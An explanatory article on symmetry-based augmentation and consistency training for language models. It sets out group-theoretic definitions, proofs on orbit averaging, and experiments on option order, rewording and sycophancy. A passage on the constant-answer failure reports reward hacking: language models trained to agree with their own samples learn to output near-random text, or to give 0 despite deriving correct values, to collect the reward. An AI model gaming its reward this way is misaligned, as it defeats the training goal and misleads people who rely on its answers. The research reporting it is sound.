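# Training language models to behave the same across changes of wording, order, framing and persona

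## Symmetry, augmentation and consistency training explained

The same request can be written as many different prompts, and a language model may answer some of them well and others badly. Two families of training methods aim to remove these differences. Augmentation adds altered copies of prompts to the training examples. Consistency training teaches a model to respond similarly to related prompts, usually with the model's own responses as the targets. Both draw on the mathematics of symmetry, which describes changes to an input that should either leave the output unchanged or change it in a predictable way.

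A user might ask a model "Which gas makes up most of the air?" with the options (A) oxygen, (B) nitrogen, (C) carbon dioxide and (D) argon. The user could instead reword the question as "Air consists mainly of which gas?", reorder the options so that oxygen is B and nitrogen is D, add "I'm fairly sure it's oxygen", or open the prompt by telling the model to speak as a ship's captain. Nitrogen is correct in all five versions, so a model that picks nitrogen for the plain version and oxygen for any of the others has a fault. When the user's opinion causes the switch, the fault is called sycophancy. Other differences between the responses are harmless or even necessary. The model can talk like a captain when told to, and its reply to the mistaken user should probably mention the mistake. After the reordering, its letter should change from B to D, because B is now oxygen.

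Some requests deserve different answers for different people, so someone has to decide which differences are faults before the mathematics can start. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, treat sycophancy, sensitivity to paraphrase and unequal treatment of users by perceived race or gender as the same kind of failure. They make an exception when a request depends on values the user has stated. Two users who state the same values should get matching answers, but the model should not impose those values on a user whose own values conflict with them.

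### Groups, orbits and the letters of a multiple-choice question

A transformation is a rule that turns one prompt into another, such as "swap the first two options". A set of transformations is a group if it includes "do nothing", if applying one member after another always has the same effect as some single member, and if every member can be undone by a member of the set. The 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways of reordering four options form a group. In *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation*, Chen, Dobriban and Lee (2019) write gx for the result of applying transformation g to an input x. If e is "do nothing", then ex must equal x, and applying the combined transformation gh must give the same result as applying h and then g, so (gh)x = g(hx). The orbit of a prompt is the set of all prompts that the transformations in the group can produce from it. The gas question's orbit contains 24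 prompts, and starting from any of them gives the same orbit.

We can treat the model as a function f from prompts to outputs. It is invariant if f(gx) = f(x), meaning the output stays the same when g changes the prompt. It is equivariant if f(gx) = g′f(x), where g′ is a matching change to the output. *Understanding Learning Invariance in Deep Linear Networks* (Duan and Montúfar, 2025) defines invariance as the special case of equivariance in which g′ does nothing. Which property a good model should have depends on what we read from its output. When the options are reordered, the chosen gas should be invariant and the chosen letter equivariant, so if g moves the second option to fourth place, g′ turns B into D.

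An experiment in *Test-Time Symmetrization* (Tahmasebi and Weber, 2026) shows why a vote across reordered options should count the content of the answers rather than their letters. Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters, answered 500 four-option science questions, each with its options in 16 random orders, and a vote over the 16 answers decided the final one. When each letter was translated back into its content before counting, the vote was right 94.6% of the time, compared with 91.8% for the original order alone. Counting the raw letters gave 24.4%, about the same as guessing, because the correct option's letter changed with the order and its votes were split four ways.

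These definitions fit changes in option order well, but they are an idealisation for most other changes to a prompt. For example, nobody can list every rewording of a question, and a rewording may change its meaning.

The function f can also stand for a model's answer, its probabilities or its activations. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. After the gas question, it might give B a probability of 0.7 and A 0.2. To compute these probabilities, its layers first produce long lists of numbers for each token, called activations. A model can be invariant at one of these levels and not at another. For example, it may choose nitrogen under both wordings of a question while the probability of that answer drops from 0.9 to 0.5. Identical activations in the last layer guarantee identical probabilities, but different activations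 can also produce the same probabilities. Fine-tuning continues a finished model's training on chosen examples, adjusting its internal weights to make the target responses more probable.

### Four routes to invariance

Augmentation changes the training data by adding reordered copies of each question, with the target adjusted to match the order. The target is B for the original and D for the copy in which nitrogen comes last. In practice, as Chen and colleagues describe, the training program draws a random transformation for each example at each step. This amounts to minimising the loss, a measure of the model's errors, averaged over the whole group. Under exact symmetry, it also makes the estimates less variable. However, the procedure does not force f(gx) = f(x). Lyle, van der Wilk and colleagues (2020) point out in *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks* that a function can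 reach a low average loss without being symmetric. In their experiments, the learned invariance failed on inputs unlike the training data.

The trainer can instead leave the data unchanged and add a penalty to the loss that grows when the responses to two versions of a prompt differ. A weight, usually written λ, sets how heavily disagreement counts relative to ordinary errors. The penalty needs no correct answers, so the trainer can compute it on unlabelled prompts. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) uses a reward for agreement instead. The method copies a four-option question under four cyclic shifts, so that each option appears in each position exactly once. It then samples several responses to each copy and adds a reward when they agree across copies. The four shifts form a group, but they leave out 20 of the 24 possible orders.

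Averaging at run time needs no training. This method runs the model on every version of the question, matches the answers by content and takes their mean, called the orbit average. The result is exactly invariant because starting from gx instead of x gives the same orbit in a different order, and order doesn't affect a mean. The method needs one run of the model per version, which is practical for 24 orders but not for a network diagram with 20 numbered nodes, which has about 2 × 10¹⁸ numberings. Tahmasebi and Weber prove that averaging over a random sample can come close to the full average, and that the sample size needs to grow only with the logarithm of the group's size.

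Voting over repeated attempts at one prompt is a poor substitute for voting over equivalent versions of it. In one test, the model had to find the tallest of 11 people from a list of comparisons. It succeeded 51% of the time in a single attempt and 79% with a vote over 16 attempts at the same prompt. With a vote over 16 versions, which reordered the comparisons and changed some from "taller than" to "shorter than", it succeeded 99% of the time. But voting does not remove errors that the versions share. When asked whether a small network contained a loop, the models tended to answer "yes" even when there was none, however the network was written down. A single attempt gave this wrong answer for 48% of the networks without a loop, and a vote over the versions gave it for 62%.

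The remaining approach is to use an architecture that treats every version the same. An ordinary language model reads the options in sequence, so its computation for each option can draw only on the options before it. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes a design that gives all the options the same position number and blocks information from passing between them. The model's computation for "nitrogen" then depends on the question and the option's own text, not on its place in the list. *LightDecision-1* (2026) also encodes the options in separate branches, then compares them in a step that uses no position information. Reordering the options reorders their internal representations and changes nothing else, so each option keeps its probability. This guarantee holds for every question, including ones unlike anything in training, but it covers only the order of the options and not a reworded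 question or a user's opinion.

Duan and Montúfar found that three of the routes lead to the same solution in one simple setting, deep linear networks, which are stacks of matrix multiplications. There, complete augmentation has the same best solution as a network with the symmetry built in, and a penalty approaches that solution as its weight grows without limit. Language models meet none of these conditions, because they are not linear and their trainers use a sample of transformations and a finite penalty. A small case closer to practice is somewhat encouraging. Tahmasebi and Weber trained a transformer (the usual design for language models) with 0.8 million parameters to count the connections in a network. When trained on one fixed format, it was perfect on that format, 85% accurate on random rewritings, and 99.5% accurate after averaging over 16 of them. A version trained on random rewritings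 from the start was already invariant and gained nothing from averaging.

### The consistency objective and the constant answer

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, write the aim of consistency training in a general form, as the minimisation of

E[d(f(x, t₁), f(x, t₂))].

x is a prompt, and t₁ and t₂ are two ways of presenting it or of sampling a response to it. The function f extracts what is being compared, which can be the answer, its probabilities or the activations. The distance d measures how far apart the two results are, and E is the average over prompts and pairs. Suppose the plain gas question gives nitrogen 0.7, oxygen 0.2 and the other gases 0.05 each, while the version with the user's opinion gives nitrogen 0.4 and oxygen 0.5. If d is half the sum of the absolute differences, this pair contributes 0.3. Training is meant to reduce these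 distances.

In this formula, f has to translate letters into content before the comparison when the options are reordered. Otherwise, training will teach the model to stick with the letter B even when nitrogen moves to another letter. The formula also doesn't specify which response should change. Nitrogen could rise from 0.4 to 0.7 in the second version or fall from 0.7 to 0.4 in the first, and the distance would be zero either way.

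A distance is never negative, so any model whose responses agree on every pair minimizes the objective. This includes a model that gives the same answer c to every prompt, because d(c, c) = 0. For ten yes-or-no questions, each asked in many wordings, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to answer that don't vary with the wording, and all of them score zero. One answers every question correctly, and two answer "yes" to everything or "no" to everything. The objective doesn't measure correctness, so it can't distinguish between them.

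Models drift to the constant answer in practice. The clearest cases come from training in which t₁ and t₂ are repeated samples from one unchanged prompt. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) rewarded a language model on maths problems whenever its answer matched the most common of its own 32 answers to the same problem. Accuracy improved at first, because the majority answer is right more often than a single attempt, and at its peak the model's accuracy on other competition problems had roughly doubled. On one large set of problems, accuracy then fell after 400 to 600 training steps, as the reward for agreement jumped. The model had begun producing near-random text followed by almost the same final answer whatever the problem. The researchers observe that this is an optimal policy under this reward.

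Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, report a starker case of this in a smaller model. In its working, the model correctly derived 68.4 grams of sugar for one science problem and a formula for the top speed of a wheel for another. It gave 0 as its final answer to both, and earned the full reward because all its samples agreed. Rewarding variety only partly solves this problem. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) proves that a pressure towards variety which treats all answers alike preserves the ranking of their probabilities. It can keep the correct answer among the samples, but cannot make it more probable than a wrong majority answer.

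Training therefore needs something besides agreement to stop the model from giving every question the same answer. Pres and colleagues recommend adding a second training signal, such as an ordinary loss on correct answers or a penalty for straying from a reference model. The alternative is to record the model's responses to one version of each prompt before training begins, and use them as fixed targets for the other versions. A constant answer then scores badly, because the recorded responses to different questions differ. However, training also copies any errors in the recorded responses. If the model answered "oxygen" to the plain gas question, it would be trained to answer "oxygen" to the other four versions.

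### From semi-supervised learning to language models

Consistency training began in semi-supervised learning, where a trainer has a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones, so the labels provided a second training signal. Earlier methods added random noise to the unlabelled inputs and penalised any change in the prediction. *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training* (Xie, Dai and colleagues, 2019) replaced the noise with realistic alterations, such as translating a text into French and back, provided they left the true label unchanged. Its loss added the penalty to the usual loss on labelled examples. With 20 labelled film reviews and a large unlabelled set, the model misclassified 4.2% of test reviews, fewer than the best earlier model trained on 25,000 labelled reviews.

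The explanation of this result also shows the limits of the method. It treats each text as a point and links two points if an alteration can turn one text into the other. Training the model to give linked texts the same label means that one labelled text can be enough for a whole connected cluster. This doesn't help the model find the right label for a cluster with no labelled text, however consistent its predictions are within that cluster.

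Zhou, He and colleagues (2022), in *Prompt Consistency for Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, penalized disagreement between versions of the instruction that states the task, instead of between versions of an example. They trained on agreement alone, without the supervised loss that Elazar and colleagues had included in a similar method in 2021. The accuracy of T0, a three-billion-parameter language model, rose on 9 of 11 datasets, by up to 10.6 percentage points.

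Without labels, collapse became a real danger. In each pair of prompts one response served as the target, and training adjusted only the other. That target still moved as the model changed, so it was no fixed reference. Training only a small number of added parameters made collapse less likely, yet on some datasets the model still ended there. Zhou and colleagues therefore chose when to stop by watching Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance:

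κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ),

where P is the share of prompt pairs that agree and Pₑ the share one would expect from the overall frequency of each label. If a model says "yes" 95% of the time, chance alone produces agreement of 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, so an observed agreement of 90.5% earns a kappa of zero. With "yes" and "no" equally common, the same agreement earns 0.81.

More recent work on language models has applied the idea to framings that should not matter. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which Africa and Mani trace back to the work of Xie and colleagues, fine-tunes a model on prompts that contain a misleading cue, paired with the model's own earlier answers to the same prompts without the cue. Those earlier answers again provide a fixed reference. Activation consistency training (ACT) uses the same pairs of prompts but matches the model's activations across each pair.

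## What is proved when the symmetry is exact

The theory of augmentation is most complete when the transformations form a group and the data are exactly symmetric under them. Averaging a model's outputs over each orbit then reduces its error, and simple formulas give the size of the reduction. The guarantees for a single model trained on transformed copies are much weaker.

### The symmetry assumption

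Chen and colleagues consider a random example X, which contains both a question and its correct answer, and assume that gX has the same distribution as X for every transformation g in the group. This is an assumption about the data, not the model. For four-option questions, it means that each question is equally likely to appear in any of its 24 orders, with the answer key adjusted to match. The assumption fails for an exam whose author prefers to put the correct answer at C, but shuffling the options of every question at random makes it true.

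Most other changes to a prompt satisfy the assumption only approximately. How often the trainer uses each transformation also matters. According to *The geometry of invariant learning* (2026), a poorly chosen distribution of transformations can make the loss on transformed examples a bad estimate of the true error, and this harm can outweigh the benefit of augmentation. For a finite group, Chen and colleagues usually give every transformation the same probability.

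Let f be any function of an example, such as the probability that a model gives to the correct answer, or the model's loss. The orbit average of f is

f̄(x) = E_g[f(gx)],

where E_g is the mean over all transformations in the group. As with averaging at run time, f̄ takes the same value at every point of an orbit.

### The invariance lemma

The invariance lemma of Chen and colleagues compares f with f̄. For a finite group, the proof takes only a few steps.

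Choose one orbit and call it O. Transformations never lead out of an orbit, so gX is in O exactly when X is. Since gX and X also have the same distribution, we can replace f(X) by f(gX) in an expectation that counts only examples from O:

E[f(X) · 1(X in O)] = E[f(gX) · 1(X in O)].

Here 1(X in O) equals 1 when X is in O and 0 otherwise. The equation holds for every g, so it still holds after we average the right-hand side over the group, which turns f(gX) into f̄(X). But f̄ has only one value on O, so the right-hand side is that value times the probability of O. Dividing both sides by this probability gives

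f̄(x) = E[f(X) | X is in the orbit of x].

The orbit average is therefore a conditional expectation. It has the lowest expected squared error of any estimate of f(X) that depends on the question but not on the order of its options.

The rest of the lemma follows from standard facts about conditional expectations. Their mean over all orbits is the overall mean, so f̄(X) and f(X) have the same mean. The law of total variance then splits the variance of f into two parts:

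Var f(X) = Var f̄(X) + E[Var_g f(gX)].

The first term on the right is the variance between orbits, and the second is the average variance within them. Replacing f by f̄ removes the variance within orbits and leaves the variance between them unchanged. Jensen's inequality also implies that E[φ(f(X))] is at least E[φ(f̄(X))] for every convex function φ, meaning one whose graph between any two points never rises above the line segment joining them.

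Suppose a test picks one of two questions at random and shows its four options in one of their four cyclic shifts. Let f be the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, wherever that answer appears.

| | Probability in the four placements | Orbit average | Variance within the orbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First question | 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.05 |
| Second question | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

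Replacing the model's eight predictions with their orbit averages keeps the mean probability at 0.7 but reduces the variance from 0.035 to 0.010. The 0.025 removed is the average variance within the orbits, (0.05 + 0) / 2. The remaining 0.010 exists because the model gives the correct answer a higher average probability on the second question, and no reordering will change that. Averaging makes this model steadier, but it doesn't raise the average probability the model gives to correct answers.

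The same numbers show how much a reordered copy improves the precision of an estimate compared with a new question. If a tester estimates the model's mean probability from n independently drawn questions of these two kinds, the variance of the estimate is 0.035/n with one placement per question and 0.010/n with all four. A hundred questions in all four placements therefore give the same precision as 350 questions in one placement each. Using all four placements takes 400 runs of the model instead of 350, because the four copies of a question are not independent, but it requires 250 fewer questions.

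### Convex and non-convex losses

The last part of the lemma explains why averaging predictions can improve a loss even though it leaves the mean prediction unchanged. Log loss is the usual training loss for language models. It equals −ln p when the model gives the correct answer probability p. For the first question, the mean log loss over the four placements is

(0.105 + 0.357 + 0.693 + 1.204) / 4 = 0.590.

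If the model gives the averaged prediction of 0.6 instead, the log loss is −ln 0.6 = 0.511. This is lower than the average of the losses at 0.3 and 0.9 because −ln p is convex. Moving from 0.6 down to 0.3 adds 0.693 to the loss, while moving up to 0.9 subtracts only 0.405. The predictions for the second question don't vary, so averaging them leaves its log loss at 0.223.

Averaging can make a loss worse if the loss is not convex, as with accuracy. Suppose the correct option gets probability 0.55 in three placements and 0.05 in the fourth, and one wrong option gets the rest. A model that picks the more probable option is right in three of the four placements. After averaging, the correct option has 0.425 and the wrong one 0.575, so the model is wrong in every placement, even though its average log loss improves from 1.20 to 0.86. A majority vote over the original four predictions would have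 chosen the correct option by three to one. Lyle and colleagues construct a similar counterexample, in which a model is narrowly right on most versions of an input and badly wrong on a few.

### Lower variance during training

The function f can also be an estimate computed from a whole dataset. Averaging the estimate over the group leaves its bias unchanged and never increases its variance, so its mean squared error cannot rise. Chen and colleagues give an example in which the error falls to zero. The data come from a bell curve with variance 1 and an unknown centre, and flipping the sign of the data is known to leave the distribution unchanged. A single draw x is an unbiased estimate of the centre, with a mean squared error of 1. Averaging x with its flipped copy gives (x + (−x)) / 2 = 0, which is exactly right because only a bell curve centred on zero has this symmetry.

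For training, the relevant functions are the loss and its gradient, the list of slopes that tells the training program how to adjust each weight. By the lemma, the loss averaged over an orbit has the same expected value as the ordinary loss and no more variance, and the same is true of the gradient. Chen and colleagues turn this into a bound on how far the trained weights will be from the best possible ones. Suppose the loss is strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature c. With n training examples, the expected squared distance between the trained and the best weights is at most

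4V / (c²n) without augmentation, and 4(V − W) / (c²n) with it,

where V is the total variance of the gradient and W is the part of it within orbits.

These are only upper limits, but Chen and colleagues also calculate the saving exactly when the number of examples grows and the number of weights stays fixed. The saving depends on how much the gradient at the best weights varies within orbits. Augmentation gains nothing if reordered copies of a question all push the weights in the same direction, but averaging cancels much of the noise if they push in very different directions. Even then, augmentation is not always as efficient as restricting the weights to symmetric solutions.

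Part of this theory holds for transformations that do not form a group. Sentence deletions, for example, have no inverses, because a deleted sentence can't be recovered from the shortened prompt alone. Chen and colleagues point out that the results on the mean, the variance and convex functions still hold if the transformed examples have the same distribution as the originals. However, the average is no longer guaranteed to be invariant. Without inverses, a shortened prompt may be transformable into only some of the versions reachable from the full prompt, so the two averages can differ.

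### Averaging predictions compared with augmentation

Lyle and colleagues compare augmentation, which averages the losses over the orbit, with feature averaging, which uses the orbit average of a network's outputs, or of one of its inner layers, as the model. In the example above, the augmented loss for the first question is 0.590 and the feature-averaged loss is 0.511. Lyle and colleagues prove more generally that, if the loss is convex, averaging any given model's predictions never increases its loss, either on the training data or on average over new data. Augmentation gives a more precise estimate of a given model's error but does not change its predictions.

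They also compare the two methods using PAC-Bayes bounds. Such a bound is an upper limit on a model's error on new data that holds with high probability. It applies to a model drawn at random from a distribution Q, which can depend on the training data. A second distribution, P, must be fixed in advance. The limit increases with the training error and with KL(Q ‖ P) / n, where KL measures how far Q has moved from P. A high KL means the data were used to single out a very specific function, so a good fit to those data is weaker evidence of a good fit to new data.

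Symmetry lowers the KL term because it reduces the number of functions to choose between. Lyle and colleagues illustrate this with functions that take several yes-or-no inputs and return yes or no. With four inputs there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 such functions. If the order of the inputs doesn't matter, the output depends only on how many of them are "yes", which leaves 2⁵ = 32 functions. Suppose the training data contain all six combinations of inputs with exactly two yeses. If a learner starts with every function equally likely and keeps those that fit the data, the KL term is 6 bits when it starts from the full set and 1 bit when it starts from the symmetric set. Feature averaging has a similar effect on neural networks, since many different networks have the same orbit average.

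The generalization bound for feature averaging is never higher than the one for augmentation. The computable bound for augmentation equals the one for ordinary training. This required a new proof, because the usual bounds assume independent examples and transformed copies are not independent. A tighter bound for augmentation exists, but it is infeasible to compute and would still be no lower than the one for feature averaging. Feature averaging keeps some of its advantage when the trainer averages over only a random sample of transformations, and the KL term in its bound falls or stays level as the sample grows.

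A lower upper bound on error does not prove that the error itself is lower, and different kinds of bound can favour different methods. Chen and colleagues use a bound based on how well a class of models can fit random noise, and augmentation does tighten that bound. Lyle and colleagues therefore tested whether their own bounds correspond to real differences. They trained three networks to recognise household objects from lists of points in space whose order is irrelevant. One network ignored the order completely, one ignored it only within each of eight blocks of points, and one had no built-in symmetry.

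| Network | Training error | Test error | KL | PAC-Bayes bound on error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No built-in symmetry | 0.002 | 0.65 | 24,957 | 1.75 |
| Ignores order within blocks | 0.172 | 0.248 | 1,992 | 0.67 |
| Ignores order completely | 0.24 | 0.245 | 944 | 0.533 |

The networks rank in the same order by bound as by test error. The bound of 1.75 is useless by itself, since an error rate cannot exceed 1, but the bound for the fully symmetric network is informative. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of symmetry, because the network without it also had many more weights. The symmetric networks ignored order by taking a maximum over the points rather than an average.

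Using feature averaging during training has its own drawbacks. Lyle and colleagues trained networks on rotated pictures of clothing. Exact averaging over the four quarter-turns lowered the variance of the gradient and the training loss, but the network overfitted. With averaging over a random sample of finer rotations, the network came to depend on the average. Its loss on individual rotations rose during training, and only the averaged prediction was good. They advise training with augmentation or with averages over a sample, and averaging the predictions when using the model.

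### The exact gain for linear models

Elesedy and Zaidi (2021), in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models*, replace upper limits with an exact calculation for squared error. They split a predictor f into its orbit average f̄ and a remainder r = f − f̄, whose average over every orbit is zero. Suppose the correct output is h(X) plus random noise, where h is invariant and the noise is independent of X with mean zero. Apart from the noise, the expected squared error of f is

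E[(h − f̄ − r)²] = E[(h − f̄)²] − 2E[(h − f̄)r] + E[r²].

The middle term is zero because, within each orbit, h − f̄ is constant and r averages to zero. Replacing f by its orbit average therefore reduces the error by exactly E[r²], the average variance within orbits. In the two-question example, where the correct output is always 1, averaging reduces the mean squared error from 0.125 to 0.100, the same difference of 0.025 found earlier.

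This result applies to any predictor, including a neural network, and it does not matter how the predictor was trained. If the data and the target are exactly symmetric, averaging over the group at run time cannot increase the squared error, and it reduces the error whenever the predictor is not already symmetric. The result doesn't tell us how large r will be after training. Elesedy and Zaidi's main theorem answers that question for a linear model under these conditions:

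- The input consists of d numbers, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero.
- The target is an invariant linear function of the input, plus independent noise with mean zero and variance σ².
- The transformations preserve lengths and angles, as reorderings of the inputs do.
- The model is the least-squares fit to n independent examples.

If n is greater than d + 1, replacing the fitted model by its orbit average lowers the expected test error by

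σ²a / (n − d − 1),

where a is the number of independent directions in the weights that average to zero over the group. With at least one such direction and some noise, the gain is strictly positive, which earlier theoretical work had not established.

With ten inputs, 31 examples and noise of variance 1, the least-squares fit has an expected error of 10/20 = 0.5 above the unavoidable noise. If every reordering of the inputs leaves the target unchanged, a symmetric model must give all ten inputs the same weight, which leaves one free number instead of ten. So a is 9, and symmetry removes 0.45 of the 0.5. If the only symmetry is a change of sign in the first input, a is 1 and the gain is 0.05. The gain also shrinks as the data grow. With 1,011 examples, even symmetry under every reordering removes only 0.009, because the ordinary fit has by then learned nearly all of the symmetry from the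 data.

When there are fewer examples than inputs, symmetry helps even without noise, because the examples do not determine the weights. With ten inputs, five noiseless examples and symmetry under every reordering of the inputs, the gain is about 0.21 if the inputs have variance 1 and the squares of the true weights sum to 1. When the number of examples is within one of the number of inputs, the expected error of the ordinary fit is infinite, and so is the gain.

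The theorem extends to equivariant targets, where transforming the input should transform the output correspondingly. Consider a linear map that takes one score for each of four options and returns four new scores. An unrestricted map has 16 free parameters. If reordering the input scores must reorder the output scores in the same way, the symmetry removes 14 dimensions and leaves two parameters, the weight on an option's own score and the weight on each of the other scores. For neural networks, Elesedy and Zaidi suggest training methods based on the same decomposition but leave their analysis to future work. They also leave open whether the best network for a symmetric target must be symmetric in every layer.

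### Why augmented training need not produce an invariant model

The average loss over an orbit can be the same whether or not the predictions within it agree. For example, a model that gives the correct answer a probability of 0.554 in all four placements has an average log loss of 0.59, and so does a model that gives it 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3.

Convexity creates some pressure towards symmetry, since predicting 0.6 in every placement would lower the loss to 0.511. Whether this can make a trained model symmetric depends on the kind of model. The orbit average of a linear model is another linear model, so training can reach it. Lyle and colleagues prove that the best linear model under augmentation is invariant if the loss is strictly convex. The orbit average of a neural network combines several copies of the network, and a single network of the same size usually cannot reproduce it. The loss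 is also not convex in the network's weights, so training can settle at a solution that isn't the best. Duan and Montúfar acknowledge that the equivalence they proved for deep linear networks generally fails for more complicated models or other losses. In their experiments, invariance was harder to learn from data for more expressive models, although the results suggest that nonlinear networks can still learn it with enough examples.

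Learned invariance failed on unfamiliar inputs in an experiment by Lyle and colleagues. They trained fully connected networks on pictures of handwritten digits or of clothing, along with copies rotated by multiples of 90 degrees, and measured how much a network's outputs varied across the four rotations of a test picture. The outputs varied little for new pictures of the kind the network had trained on. But as the digit network became more consistent on digits, it became less consistent on clothing. The rotations were the same for both, so the network had learned how to treat rotated digits rather than a general rule about rotation. Duan and Montúfar also cite experiments by Moskalev and colleagues in which invariance learned by augmentation deteriorated quickly as the data changed, while networks trained with an explicit penalty stayed close to invariant.

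More recent work proves exact symmetry for an average over many training runs. If the training loss is symmetric, its minima come in matching sets. With two answer options, for example, a solution that slightly favours the first may have a mirror image that favours the second. A single run ends at one of them, but runs from random starting weights are equally likely to end at either, so their average favours neither option. *Boosting Data Augmentation with Stochastic Weight Averaging* (Huang, Flinth and Gerken, 2026) states that augmentation gives a single network approximate symmetry, and that exact symmetry holds only in expectation over the starting weights. Approximating that expectation requires many separate training runs, so the paper proposes averaging the weights from several points near the end of one run, which takes less compute. On image and molecule classification tasks, this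 brought networks closer to symmetry but did not make them exactly symmetric.

*Equivariance and Augmentation for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Dong, Flinth and Gerken, 2026) gives conditions under which one training run is enough for exact symmetry. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single value for each, and its prediction is an average over that distribution. If the prior and the starting distribution are both symmetric, each step of augmented training keeps the distribution symmetric. If the training objective has only one optimum, that optimum is symmetric too. Both results require that every transformation of the input has an equivalent transformation of the weights.

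Fine-tuning a language model doesn't meet these conditions. It starts from one set of pretrained weights, which may already favour certain option letters or wordings, and nothing ensures that the loss has a single minimum. It is also unclear what change to the weights would correspond to reordering the options in a prompt. The theorems therefore don't establish how close to invariant a fine-tuned model will be, even for a change as simple as option order.

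## Why most changes to a prompt are only approximate symmetries

Reordering the options of a multiple-choice question comes close to meeting every condition of the theorems on exact symmetry. Most other changes that a model should ignore do not, because some don't form a group and others form one but sometimes change the correct answer. Weaker results cover these cases and bound the harm that an approximate symmetry can do.

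### The group axioms, one change at a time

Any set of transformations can include "do nothing", so if a set isn't a group, either chaining two of its transformations can produce one outside the set, or some transformation has no inverse in the set. The correct answer must also follow a fixed rule when the prompt is transformed, such as staying the same. Otherwise the trainer won't know what target to give the transformed prompt.

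| Change | Chaining stays in the set | Every change has an inverse | The correct answer follows a fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering options | Yes | Yes | Yes, with rare exceptions |
| Adding a cue | Yes | No | Yes, if the cue is irrelevant |
| Rewording | Only if the set includes changes of meaning | Not in general | Usually |
| Swapping personas or political sides | Yes | Yes | Only for some questions |

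The exceptions for reordering are options that mention other options, such as "both A and B".

Cues pass the chaining test, because adding "I'm fairly sure it's oxygen" and then "my teacher agrees" amounts to adding one longer cue. But adding a cue has no inverse, because no further sentence turns the wrapped prompt (the request with the cue) back into the clean prompt (the request alone). Including deletion in the set doesn't help, because deletion has no inverse either. For a single fixed cue, a switch that adds the sentence when it is absent and deletes it when it is present solves this problem. Using the switch twice restores the original prompt, so the switch and "do nothing" form a group. The theorems would then require users to send the clean and wrapped versions equally often, which is unlikely.

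Rewording fails more gradually. Consider this chain:

- Which gas makes up most of the air?
- Which gas is the main one in the air?
- Which is the most important gas in the air?
- Which gas in the air matters most to us?

Few people would object to any single step, but the answer has changed from nitrogen to oxygen. If a set contains every small rewording and is closed under chaining, it must also contain the rewording that turns the first question into the last. In practice, a trainer can have a set of rewordings that is closed under chaining or one that preserves meaning, but probably not both.

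Some long chains of rewordings settle into a cycle instead of drifting like this. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had eight language models from 2024 reword English sentences for 15 rounds, each starting from the previous output. The models soon began to alternate between two similar versions. On a scale where 1 is an exact match, GPT-4o's sentences had an average similarity of 0.81 to the ones two rounds earlier. The first steps were hard to reverse, because the models gave the earlier wording a low probability as a rewording of the later one. In one chain, "steamrolling the opposition" had become "dominating the minority" by the seventh round. The next two rounds changed "dominating" to "overpowering" and back. The models could therefore reverse changes between wordings they tended to produce, but they didn't recover the human original.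 The experiment compared texts rather than answers, so it didn't measure how often rewording changes the correct answer.

Swapping "Democrat" and "Republican" throughout a prompt satisfies both axioms, since a second swap restores the original. But the answer to "May the Democrats hold a rally in this park?" should stay the same after the swap, while the answer to "Did the Democrats hold the White House in 2010?" should change from yes to no, so no single rule for the answer covers both questions.

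Pres and colleagues use a function d to handle their exception for users with different values. For each kind of prompt, d equals 1 if the principles of two groups of users call for different responses, and 0 if identical responses are acceptable. They add that a user's group should be based on preferences the user has volunteered, not inferred from protected attributes such as race. Someone still has to decide the value of d, and Pres and colleagues believe current language models could do this.

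### The bias that augmentation adds

Chen and colleagues extend their theory to data that are only approximately symmetric. Averaging an estimate over the group still removes its variance within orbits, but it can now shift the mean. They measure the shift with the Wasserstein-1 distance, which is the smallest average distance that the values in one distribution must move to turn it into another. If an estimate is always 0.8 on the original data, but on transformed data it is 0.8 nine times in ten and 0.3 otherwise, the distance is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05.

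Let D be this distance between the estimates on the original and the transformed data, averaged over all transformations. Averaging the estimate over the group moves its mean by at most D. The change in its mean squared error lies between

−v − Δ and −v + Δ, where Δ = D(D + 2b + 4m).

Here v is the average variance within orbits, b is the size of the original estimate's bias, and m is the largest absolute value the estimate can take. When the symmetry is exact, D is zero and the error falls by v.

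Suppose an unbiased estimate always lies between −0.5 and 0.5 and has a variance of 0.025 within orbits. If D is 0.01, Δ is 0.0201, so averaging lowers the error by at least 0.0049. If D is 0.02, Δ is 0.0404, so averaging could lower the error by as much as 0.065 or raise it by as much as 0.015. The bound guarantees an improvement only when D is below about 0.012, though averaging may well help above that too.

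The bias from augmentation matters more as the number of examples, n, grows. With many examples, augmented training approaches θ_G, the best weights for the augmented data, rather than θ₀, the best weights for the original data. The squared distance between θ_G and θ₀ does not depend on n, but the reduction in variance from augmentation shrinks in proportion to 1/n. If the reduction is 0.5/n and the squared distance is 0.001, augmentation is better with fewer than 500 examples and worse with more.

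This result defines bias relative to the original data, which isn't always the standard a trainer wants. If an exam's author prefers to put the correct answer at C, shuffling the options moves the best weights away from those that score highest on that author's exams. This shift is bias under the theorem, but a trainer who wants the model to ignore position would want it.

### When a few rewordings change the correct answer

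Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, distinguish three kinds of symmetry, which they illustrate by turning handwritten digits upside down. A 0 is still a 0, so the symmetry is correct. A 6 becomes a 9, so the symmetry is incorrect. A 4 becomes a shape that doesn't occur in the data, so the symmetry is extrinsic. Garbled text from an automatic rewriter would be an extrinsic change to a prompt. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry* (2022) described incorrect symmetry as always harmful and suggested that extrinsic symmetry might help. Wang, Zhu and colleagues show that extrinsic symmetry can also do harm.

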